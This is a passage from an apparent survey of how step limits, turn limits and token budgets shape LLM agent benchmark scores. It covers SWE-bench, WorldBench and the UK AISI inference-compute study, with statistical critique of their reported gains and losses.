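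*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of questions about scientific papers, most often four to six per series. Agents have to find the papers, read figures and tables, and combine what they found. An episode counts as a success only if every answer is correct. Dong and colleagues allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the success rate and sharply reduced the number of errors caused by the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 changed neither much.

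Another restriction had a much larger effect. Agents normally have no tools on the last question of an episode and must rely on what they have already collected. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on that question too, the success rate rose substantially. Agents that had forgotten or misread a table could open the paper again, whereas extra calls on the earlier questions had helped them little. Even when the step limit is generous, it can therefore be easy to overlook a restriction on what the agent may do with its steps.

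### Agents that leave steps unused

In SceneActBench, by Zhao and colleagues, some of the best agents stopped long before the step limit. The agents write code for Blender, a 3D modeling program, to reproduce what is shown in images or video frames. The limits are 30 steps for arranging furniture or finding a camera's position, 35 for rebuilding a room, 60 for moving the parts of an object such as a cabinet, and 80 for animating a scene. A geometric comparison scores each result from 0 to 100, so partly correct work counts.

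| Agent | Overall score | Share of allowed steps used | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 50.2 | 34.3% | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.9 | 82.9% | 39.1 |
| GPT 5.4, medium effort | 48.7 | 32.8% | 19.9 |

Opus used about two and a half times as large a share of its allowed steps as Doubao and GPT 5.4 did, and scored about the same. If Zhao and colleagues had halved all the limits, they would have cut off many Opus runs but probably few of the others, and Opus could have dropped in the ranking. Higher limits would probably have changed little for Doubao and GPT 5.4, which were already ending most runs on their own. The ranking of agents can therefore depend on the step limit even when their scores at the standard limit are almost equal.

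That order is uncertain. Each agent attempted each case once, and when Zhao and colleagues repeatedly resampled the cases, Doubao came first 64% of the time, Opus 19% and GPT 5.4 17%.

An agent that stops early may have left work undone rather than finished efficiently. In the task with moving parts, Doubao moved only 13 of the 391 parts that should have moved, while Opus moved 255. But their scores were fairly close, 59.6 and 63.7, because the measure depends on how far the worst part is from its correct position, and leaving a small drawer closed produces only a small error. A pass-or-fail check that required every part to move would have separated the two agents much more clearly.

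Across the eleven agents, those that used a larger share of their steps tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Weaker agents may need more attempts, so this doesn't show that the extra steps lowered scores. Ranaldi and colleagues found a similar pattern within each model on WorldBench, where long runs succeeded less often than short ones, but hard tasks also produce long runs. Neither comparison shows how the same agent would do on the same task if it were allowed more steps.

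### When success falls at a higher limit

A success curve drawn from one set of runs can't fall as the step limit rises, because it counts each success at the step where the run ended. If the agent is run separately at each limit, its score can be lower at a higher limit. On WorldBench, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 49.6% at 40 steps and 49.5% at 50, a difference of about two tasks in 1,600.

The drop of 0.1 points, or two tasks, is far too small to show a real fall in performance. When an agent repeats the same tasks, some results change by chance. If d results change and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √d tasks. With 100 changed results in 1,600 tasks, that is ten tasks, or about 0.6 points. A real fall is still possible on this benchmark, because an agent might have everything right at step 40 without having declared itself finished, and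 then damage an unrelated file at step 45.

The same caution applies to small gains. GPT-4o's three or four additional tasks on DSAgentBench could easily be due to chance. The WorldBench gains between 30 and 50 steps are also small, but all six models improved, which would happen only about one time in 64 if the higher limit made no difference. The increase of 64 tasks on Odysseys is far too large to be due to chance.

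Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found larger falls in success in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their General AgentBench combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for web search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and gives agents the tools for all the tasks at once. Li and colleagues tested five models with increasing budgets. Success usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, but in some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start.

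Unlike a step limit, these budgets are measured in tokens of accumulated conversation, and the agent has to use them up. When it tries to finish, the scaffold replaces its final action with an instruction to keep working. An agent that already has the right answer could stop under an ordinary step limit, but here it must continue and may abandon that answer. The falls therefore show a risk of forcing agents to continue, and they are not good evidence that raising a limit does harm.

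Li and colleagues also found that answers to many individual tasks switched back and forth between right and wrong as the budget grew. They suggest that the long history may interfere with the agent's reasoning, so that it loses an answer it had found earlier. They also suggest that the agent may have taken a different path by chance, since each budget involved a fresh run. Repeated switching in both directions fits chance at least as well as interference, which alone should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

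Scores on the smaller groups of tasks can change considerably by chance. The reasoning group has 75 tasks. If 12 of them change outcome between two budgets by chance, the standard deviation of the net change is about 3.5 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points, so a fall of five points would be unremarkable.

Li and colleagues propose a paired test to deal with this. For each task i, they take the difference between its estimated success probability at one budget and at the next:

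dᵢ = p̂ᵢ,ₖ₊₁ − p̂ᵢ,ₖ.

They average these differences over the tasks, then resample the tasks many times to find a lower confidence bound for the average gain. Comparing each task with itself is sensible because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. But a lower bound can only show that success rose. If it is below zero, success may have fallen, stayed the same or risen slightly. To show a fall, the upper bound must also be below zero. Running each task several times at each budget would also help, because a single run can't distinguish a task the agent always solves from one it solves half the time.

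### A test for a binding limit

Readers can often judge whether a step limit held down success rates by comparing the share of runs it stopped with the gain in success when the researchers raised it. Dividing the gain by the share of stopped runs shows roughly what fraction of those runs only needed more steps.

| Benchmark and agent | Limits | Runs stopped at the lower limit | Gain in points | Gain divided by stopped runs |
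|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 → 200 | 39% | 32.0 | 82% |
| WorldBench, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30 → 50 | 10% | 0.3 | 3% |
| WorldBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 30 → 50 | 34% | 1.9 | 6% |
| WorldBench, EuroLLM-9B | 30 → 50 | 58% | 1.1 | 2% |
| DSAgentBench, GPT-4o | 15 → 50 | about 71% | 1.3 | 2% |

The figure of 71% for GPT-4o is an estimate that applies the 94% from the inspected failures to all of its failures.

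If the limit stopped many runs and the gain from raising it is large, as on Odysseys, the lower score was mostly due to the limit. If it stopped many runs but the gain is small, as with EuroLLM-9B and GPT-4o, the agents were stuck, and a higher limit would mainly have lengthened the runs. If it stopped few runs, as with Gemini-3.1-Pro, raising it could add little to the score.

This last case needs only one set of runs, because adding the share of stopped runs to the success rate gives a rough ceiling, as it did for agents A and B. Gemini-3.1-Pro could therefore have reached at most about 59% on WorldBench. For Opus on Odysseys, the ceiling is 83.5% from the 100-step runs and 86.0% from the 200-step runs. The ceiling could not have risen if the longer runs had continued the shorter ones, so at least five tasks must have gone differently for a reason other than the higher step limit, most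 likely chance.

The number of stopped runs can overstate how many failures a step limit causes, because some stopped runs have already succeeded. On DSAgentBench, every success of OpenAI's computer-using agent took exactly 15 steps, presumably because the agent never declared itself finished. A count of errors caused by the limit, however, may be too low. Dong and colleagues put such errors into a residual category that makes up only about 3% of all errors, but they classify each failed episode by its first mistake. If an agent opened the wrong paper and then ran out of steps, they would count a search error.

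The size of the increase also matters. If Jang and colleagues had raised the limit on Odysseys only from 100 to 120 steps, Opus would have gained six points, equivalent to about 15% of the stopped runs, and most of the stopped runs would have seemed unable to succeed. Doubling the limit is a safer test. To save money, an evaluator can continue only the stopped runs from their saved state. Restarting those tasks from the beginning would be less reliable, because the agent would get a second attempt at tasks it had failed, and some of the gain would come from luck.

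## Turn limits on software repair tasks

In most of the experiments so far, researchers raised a limit to see how many more tasks an agent would solve. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) instead let coding agents work without a limit first, then imposed limits to see how much money this would save and how many fewer tasks the agents would solve. Their study first appeared in October 2025 and tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old.

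### Repairs without a limit

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report or request along with the project's code, and submits its changes to the code as a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes tests that the agent never sees. Gao and Peng used a random sample of 100 tasks with about the same mix of projects as the full set.

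The TRAE Agent scaffold gives the model a file editor, a shell and a "task done" command. The scaffold saves the patch only when the model calls that command, so a model that runs out of steps first submits nothing, even if it has already fixed the bug.

| Model | Solved | Steps, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 44 | 52 | 63.75 | 57.0 | $5.85 |
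| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 19 | 28.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | $4.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 38.75 | 49.5 | 66.25 | 56.4 | $3.22 |

Gemini usually took the fewest steps, but some very long runs raised its mean well above its median. It also cost more than GPT-4.1. Most of Gemini's $408 total went on repeatedly processing long histories, and output tokens account for at most $65, although Gao and Peng attribute the higher cost to its wordy reasoning.

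### Limits with a countdown

In the second strategy, Gao and Peng set a fixed limit at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the step counts in each model's unrestricted runs. For Claude, these limits were 44, 52 and 64 steps. After every tool result, the scaffold added a reminder of how many steps the agent had left.

The third strategy starts with a lower limit and the same countdown. If the agent runs out of steps before finishing, the scaffold extends the limit once. Claude, for example, might get 52 steps and then 12 more. The table lists the number of tasks solved out of 100, the total steps and the total cost.

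| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75; 5,704; $585 | 63; 3,925; $408 | 62; 5,641; $322 |
| Fixed, 75th percentile | 71; 4,958; $447 | 65; 2,808; $129 | 57; 4,695; $198 |
| Fixed, 50th | 63; 4,512; $384 | 52; 2,314; $82 | 57; 4,049; $163 |
| Fixed, 25th | 60; 4,107; $313 | 26; 1,749; $51 | 49; 3,415; $120 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70; 4,532; $387 | 64; 2,382; $98 | 59; 4,069; $174 |
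| 25th, extended to 50th | 64; 4,150; $324 | 55; 2,056; $78 | 57; 3,500; $123 |

Among the fixed limits, Gao and Peng favor the 75th percentile. This limit cut costs by 24% to 68%, while the number of solved tasks across the three models fell only from 200 to 193. For Claude, raising the limit from the 50th to the 75th percentile gained eight solved tasks at about $8 each, and removing the limit gained four more at about $35 each. The case is weaker for GPT-4.1, which solved 57 tasks at either percentile and cost $35 less at the 50th.

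Gao and Peng ran each setting only once, so the small differences are uncertain. If 20 of a model's 100 results changed by chance between two settings, the standard deviation of the net change would be about 4.5 tasks. Claude's loss of four tasks and Gemini's gain of two are both smaller than that.

Gao and Peng suggest that moderate urgency made Gemini more focused. To test this, they ran one task ten times with a turn limit and ten times without. Gemini solved it eight times with the limit and four times without, but the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the limit, because they chose a task that Gemini had previously solved with the limit and failed without it.

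The savings are much less doubtful. With a limit at the 75th percentile, Gemini took 28% fewer steps but processed 65% fewer input tokens, because each step processes the whole history again and the history is longest at the end of a run. Google also charged up to twice as much for prompts above 200,000 tokens, which accounts for about $65 of the $278 saved. Gao and Peng had turned caching off, and the savings would probably be smaller with it on.

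### What the longest runs contain

A turn limit does little harm if the runs it stops would have failed anyway. Gao and Peng report how many unrestricted runs exceeded each turn-count percentile and how many successes came before it. Subtracting the success counts gives the number of successes in each group of runs that the percentiles separate.

| Unrestricted runs by length | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
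|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 24 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 24 of 29 |
| Second quarter | 22 of 25 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| Third quarter | 17 of 23 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Longest quarter | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The longest runs failed more often, but between a third and a half of them succeeded. If the scaffold had simply cut them off, the three models would have lost 12, 9 and 8 tasks. The smaller losses in the live test therefore depended on the agents finishing sooner when they were shown the countdown.

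Long runs can also be successful attempts at hard tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on the full SWE-bench Verified set. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among agents attempting the same task, those that solved it averaged 44.0 steps and those that failed averaged 39.6. An agent's failed runs are longer partly because the tasks it fails on are harder.

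The comparison within tasks has a weakness too, because the agents that solve a task tend to be the stronger ones, and stronger agents may work more thoroughly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, avoided both problems by running each of eight models four times on every task. Success rose slightly from the cheapest of the four runs to the second cheapest and then leveled off, so longer runs by the same agent on the same task were not usually more successful. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

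A percentile limit is still a crude rule because it stops long runs whether or not they are succeeding, and it puts more successes at risk as the agent improves. Suppose an agent solves 95 of 100 tasks. At least 20 of its 25 longest runs must be successes, so cutting it off at the 75th percentile would lower its score by at least 20 percentage points unless it learned to finish sooner.

### Stopping an agent and telling it

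To estimate the effect of the reminders, Gao and Peng calculated what each model would have scored if the agent hadn't been told about the limit. They took the unrestricted runs and counted every success that came after the limit as a failure.

| Limit | Claude, silent | Claude, countdown | Gemini, silent | Gemini, countdown | GPT-4.1, silent | GPT-4.1, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 63% | 71% | 54% | 65% | 54% | 57% |
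| 50th | 46% | 63% | 39% | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| 25th | 24% | 60% | 20% | 26% | 24% | 49% |

Cutting off recorded runs gives a reasonable estimate of how an agent performs under a silent limit, one it isn't told about. The design therefore separates the effect of stopping the agent from the effect of telling it about the limit, though it compares old runs with new ones. But it doesn't show how the countdown helps. The agent may repair the bug in fewer steps, or it may only cut short its final checks and submit a patch it already had. Gao and Peng didn't test a silent limit at which the scaffold submits the current patch.

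In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested the patch after every command. A silent limit at the 75th percentile saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 points, much like the silent limits in Gao and Peng's table. When the scaffold submitted the current patch at the limit, the saving was the same and the success rate fell by at most 4.3 points. Most of the loss under silent limits therefore seems to have come from throwing away finished work, though the exact figures may be off because the scoring missed some of the agent's edits.

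A turn limit could discard a finished patch. After its own tests first passed, Qwen ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* includes a live comparison of Gemini 3 Flash with and without a running count of its remaining tool calls, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the count, the success rate rose from 36.8% to 55.4% under a 50-call limit, at almost the same cost per task, and from 63.0% to 70.0% under a 70-call limit. The count came with advice on how to use the budget, however, so the advice may explain part of the gain.

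Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They tested a small open model four times on each of 136 short programs with bugs, under a cap of 1,532 tokens, which allows about two attempts.

| Condition | Solved |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Silent cap | 53.5% |
| Cap and an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% |
| Cap and a sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |

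Telling the agent its turn budget helped more than saying nothing, but an unrelated sentence of similar length helped at least as much. A running countdown also did no better than a neutral message. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, Nabi and colleagues would have attributed a 4.4-point gain to the budget information.

The two results are easier to reconcile if a countdown mainly prompts the agent to submit in time. In Nabi and colleagues' scaffold, every response contains a complete program, which the scaffold tests immediately. The agent has no separate patch to submit before the limit, and with only two attempts it has little to plan. In a repository, an agent can easily spend all its steps reading and testing. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports adding a step counter because agents without one tended to explore until the limit and submit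 nothing.

Telling an agent its step limit may also change how much it does in each step. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, the prompt tells the agent to combine independent API calls into one block of code, because a block counts as one step. An agent that does this can do the same work in fewer steps.

### Limits that respond to the run

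In all six of Gao and Peng's comparisons, extending the turn limit on demand cost 6% to 24% less than setting the higher limit from the start. Agents whose limit was extended from the 50th to the 75th percentile solved 193 tasks in total, the same number as agents given the 75th-percentile limit from the start.

An agent can finish an easy task early under either strategy, and the maximum number of steps is the same (64 for Claude). This casts doubt on Gao and Peng's explanation that a high fixed limit wastes steps on easy tasks. Until the extension, the only difference is that the countdown starts from 52 instead of 64. Unless the saving is due to chance, it must come from what the agent believes about its limit, so it might shrink if agents learned to expect the extension.

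In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) use a time limit to decide when to switch from a small model to a larger one. The small model tries each task first, and if it fails or runs out of time, the larger model starts the task from the beginning. In a simulation based on recorded runs, this saved 16.4% of computing cost without lowering the success rate. Choosing the model by the known difficulty of each task would have saved 17.9%.

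Yang and colleagues tried stopping the agent once its own tests had passed twice on the same patch. On 386 new runs, this rule saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, although the true drop could be more than two points. In a second scaffold, where the agent more often improved its patch after the tests passed, the rule saved 54% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 2.8 points.

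Asking the agent whether it was finished worked badly. When its tests first passed, it agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of cases. When it carried on, the patch was usually already correct.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Scale AI first ran agents on *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark of the same kind, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the official scaffold doesn't show the agent these limits, but it submits the current patch when the agent reaches one. Scale AI nevertheless concluded that the limits had reduced performance and reran the agents with a limit of 250 steps and no cost limit. In the new runs, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 42.7% of the tasks, according to Scale AI's leaderboard. The same model had needed a median of 52 steps on easier tasks in Gao and Peng's scaffold, so the original limit of 50 was probably too low for it on *SWE-Bench Pro*.

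With a generous limit, newer agents rarely run out of steps. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark on software for running AI models, agents had 350 steps and 210 minutes, and 2.4% of 1,749 attempts failed because they reached a limit. None of these studies tests Gao and Peng's percentile limits with a countdown on the strongest models of 2026, so Gao and Peng's figures for savings and losses may not apply to those models.

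A limit set at a percentile of one model's step counts almost certainly doesn't carry over to other models or prompts. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning most often took 120 to 140 steps, about twice GPT-4.1's 75th percentile. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compared two kinds of written guidance under a limit of 50 steps. Agents told to reproduce and trace a bug before patching it solved 23.4% of tasks, while those given simpler advice solved 29.8%, probably because the longer procedure left too few steps for the repair. An evaluator who wants a percentile limit therefore needs a new set of unrestricted runs for each model and prompt. Gao and Peng's unrestricted runs cost about $1,315 for 100 tasks and three models.

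## Token budgets in place of step limits

A token budget is easier to apply to different agents than a step limit, because it doesn't depend on how many steps each agent divides its work into. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of how the scores of up to 12 models change as the token budget grows.

### Seven benchmarks in one scaffold

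| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 jobs in a command line | 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software changes | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 100 expert-level academic questions | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical questions, graded against physicians' lists | 10 million |
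| Cyber CTFs | 71 self-contained cybersecurity tasks | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | one 32-step cybersecurity exercise | 100 million |

AISI ran the first five benchmarks for this study, using three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Every model worked in the same simple scaffold and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. The scaffold used compaction, so a run could continue far longer than the model's context window would otherwise allow. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, AISI reused earlier results from ten and five models, respectively.

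The model has no tools on HLE and HealthBench, so these benchmarks test the value of extra thinking and extra attempts, not of longer work in an environment.

The agent may submit more than once. After each submission, the scaffold prompts it to consider whether its approach is likely to be correct, then to refine the answer or try something different. In the no-feedback condition, the agent gets the same acknowledgement whether the answer is right or wrong. In the feedback condition, the scaffold flags wrong answers and ends the run when an answer is right. On HealthBench, the feedback is the number of points scored. A run also ends when the agent uses up its token budget, or when it has submitted at least three times in a row and a judge model rates all the answers equivalent.

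AISI then draws a success curve with tokens on the horizontal axis. A run counts as solved from the point where the agent first submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one.

### Turns and minutes converted to tokens

AISI converted published limits into tokens to compare its budgets with ordinary practice. SWE-Bench Pro has used limits of 50 and 250 turns. TerminalBench gives each task its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. AISI counted the tokens that each of its own long runs had processed before the published limit would have stopped it. It averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models.

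The SWE-Bench Pro limits came to 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns meant 34 times as many tokens. If every turn added the same amount of text, the formula for rereading the history would give about 25 times as many tokens, so later turns probably added more text than early ones.

The TerminalBench limits came to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, but this conversion is rougher. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that once an agent uses tools, elapsed time includes waiting for them as well as generating text, so it is no longer proportional to tokens. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a program to compile uses almost no tokens during that time.

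### How much the larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the token budget rises from the upper end of the usual range to AISI's largest budget. The increase ranges from a factor of 1.4 on TerminalBench to 625 on HealthBench, so the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases, log₁₀(largest budget / usual budget).

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
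|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

AISI concludes that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual token budgets. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the budget increase was small, and AISI reports that all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The 7.3 million figure also comes from the longest time limit on any task, and most tasks allow far less time.

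The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because a single task is worth 8.3 points.

AISI's later summary for a general audience, *More compute, more capability*, gives different numbers. It reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that HLE improved by about 22% up to 5 million tokens. It doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The HLE figure must be relative, because the whole gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points and the curve never falls. It would mean a rise from about 34% to 42%. The software figure appears in the same sentence, so it is probably relative too. Since the two software benchmarks ended at 66% and 67%, that would be a gain of about 13 points.

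The 25% gain and the much smaller gains in the table are compatible because they start from different budgets. One million tokens is near the low end of what published evaluations allow, and 7.3 and 16 million are at the high end. An evaluator who still used 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro would miss much of what an agent can do, but would miss very little with 250.

According to the same summary, about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only at 10 million tokens or more. This figure is a share of tasks, not a gain in the average success rate, and it does not cover software tasks.

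On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

As with step limits, a larger budget could at most have solved the unsolved runs that the budget stopped. Their share in the feedback condition was 13.2% on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on HLE and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. In almost all the other failures, the scaffold stopped the run because the agent kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would not have helped those runs, though a different scaffold might have.

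### Resubmission and feedback

Most agent benchmarks accept one submission, so the agent has to decide when its work is good enough. AISI's protocol is easier, even without feedback, because an agent can submit ten answers and pass if any of them is right. The curves alone don't show how much of a gain comes from longer work and how much from extra guesses. The next table gives AISI's separate results for the two conditions in percentage points, which helps distinguish these effects.

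| Benchmark | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain from resubmission, with feedback | Gain from larger budget, no feedback | Gain from larger budget, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

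Resubmission gains measure how much the best submission in a run improves on the first. They overlap with the budget gains because later submissions also use tokens.

Feedback made the largest difference on HLE. The published gains and ratios imply that about 24% of first answers were correct. The share of runs with at least one correct answer rose to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it, so a headline figure that pools the two conditions does not represent either one. The agents typically made 12 or 13 submissions before reaching most of the gain, so they used much of the extra budget to make further guesses.

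On FrontierMath without feedback, by contrast, resubmission added only 5.3 points over the whole run, while raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.4. At least 6 points must therefore have come from runs whose first submission was correct but arrived after the first million tokens. A limit of 1 million tokens would have cut these runs off before they produced an answer.

On SWE-Bench Pro, asking the agent to look again, without telling it anything about its first patch, raised the success rate from about 53% to 66%. Nearly doubling the budget had a much smaller effect. AISI also rescored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission. It says that this lowered scores on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents reach a correct answer and keep it. The claim about SWE-Bench Pro can be true only of the last submission, since the first scored 12.7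 points below the best. The gain would remain even if the evaluator accepted only the agent's final patch.

HealthBench agents, by contrast, often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so scoring them on their best submission overstates their performance. Their answers are short, which may explain why resubmission helped even though the curve is flat. Three submissions probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens, and AISI found that three were enough for 90% of the gain.

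The request to continue may itself matter, since *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* found that a larger tool-call budget did not help web-search agents that weren't told about it. AISI's scaffold doesn't leave the decision to continue entirely to the agent.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can spend them on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. AISI compared the two using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If c of n recorded runs solved the task within their share of the budget, the estimate is

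pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With ten recorded runs and k = 10, a task counts as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
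| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

At the largest budget, ten short runs did better on average than one long run on every benchmark, but the advantage was small on the three benchmarks where agents use tools. An agent loses little by starting over on an exam question, but in a software project it loses the files it has edited, the packages it has installed and the test results it has saved. Each new run starts from the original project and has to read the code and reproduce the problem again. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only when each of the ten runs had at least 2.3 million tokens.

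A fresh start helps most when a long run has stopped producing new ideas. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested methods in which a model repeatedly builds on its earlier answers. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs became trapped within four rounds in a set of answers that they never left. Mixing models within a run made this less common, which suggests that separate runs help partly by adding variety, which a single run could also provide.

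The scores for ten runs are also achievable in practice only if someone can recognize the correct answer among ten. When Li and colleagues had agents choose one of their own attempts, by majority vote or with a model as judge, the agents consistently scored below pass@k. AISI reports that a model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, but only in a small pilot.

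Another problem is that some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably noise from AISI's judge model. The judge's scores differed from the consensus of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs from about 0 to 1. Pass@10 takes the best of ten scores, so it favors errors that are too high. AISI argues that the errors cancel out because they are about equally often too high and too low, but that holds only for an average score. An answer that deserves 0.30 would pass the threshold of 0.38 about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time if the errors were independent. They are not fully independent, so the true inflation is smaller. The gain on HLE is much more secure, because the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers there.

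AISI pooled runs with and without feedback for this comparison, reasoning that the first submission comes before any feedback. But one long HLE run scored 41.7%, far above the 24% for first submissions, so answers given after feedback must count too. The pattern still seems to hold, since AISI found the same results when it rescored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission.

### Earlier results on cybersecurity tasks

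AISI had already seen large effects of the token budget on cybersecurity tasks. In March 2026, it and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with budgets of 50 million tokens for AISI's runs and 1,000 turns for Irregular's. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens).

Each doubling of the budget thus adds about b percentage points. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds five points, so does going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes 25 times as many additional tokens. The line can't continue forever, because success rates can't exceed 100%. It also describes an average over tasks; on any one task, the agent may fail at every budget up to some point and succeed beyond it.

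Runs with the 50-million-token limit were still fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. On difficult tasks, this cost initially fell as the budget grew, because more attempts succeeded, then rose because the extra tokens mostly lengthened runs that still failed.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar relationship on longer exercises, including the 32-step one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased scores by up to 59%. That figure is almost certainly a relative gain rather than percentage points. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so a gain of 59 percentage points would bring its average to 28.7 of the 32 steps, but the best single run completed only 22.

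AISI saw no plateau in that test. The June paper covered five models on the same exercise, and three were still improving at the largest budget. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

### Larger gains for newer models

AISI measured how steeply each model's success rate rises per tenfold increase in tokens once the model has begun to solve tasks. On the shorter cybersecurity tasks, newer models almost always had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between slope and release date across ten models. The correlation was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The general claim in AISI's summary that newer models gain more from extra compute is therefore supported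 mostly by the cybersecurity results.

Newer models don't need larger budgets for tasks that older ones could already solve. On tasks that all the models solved, AISI's estimates imply that the newest used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest in cybersecurity, 39% fewer on TerminalBench and 22% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Larger budgets matter because newer models can also solve harder tasks, which take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from a real improvement in how well a model uses extra compute on a given task, and suggests that such improvement explains only a minor part of the progress in 2025. In either case, a score from a low-budget evaluation leaves out many of the tasks on which the newer model is better.

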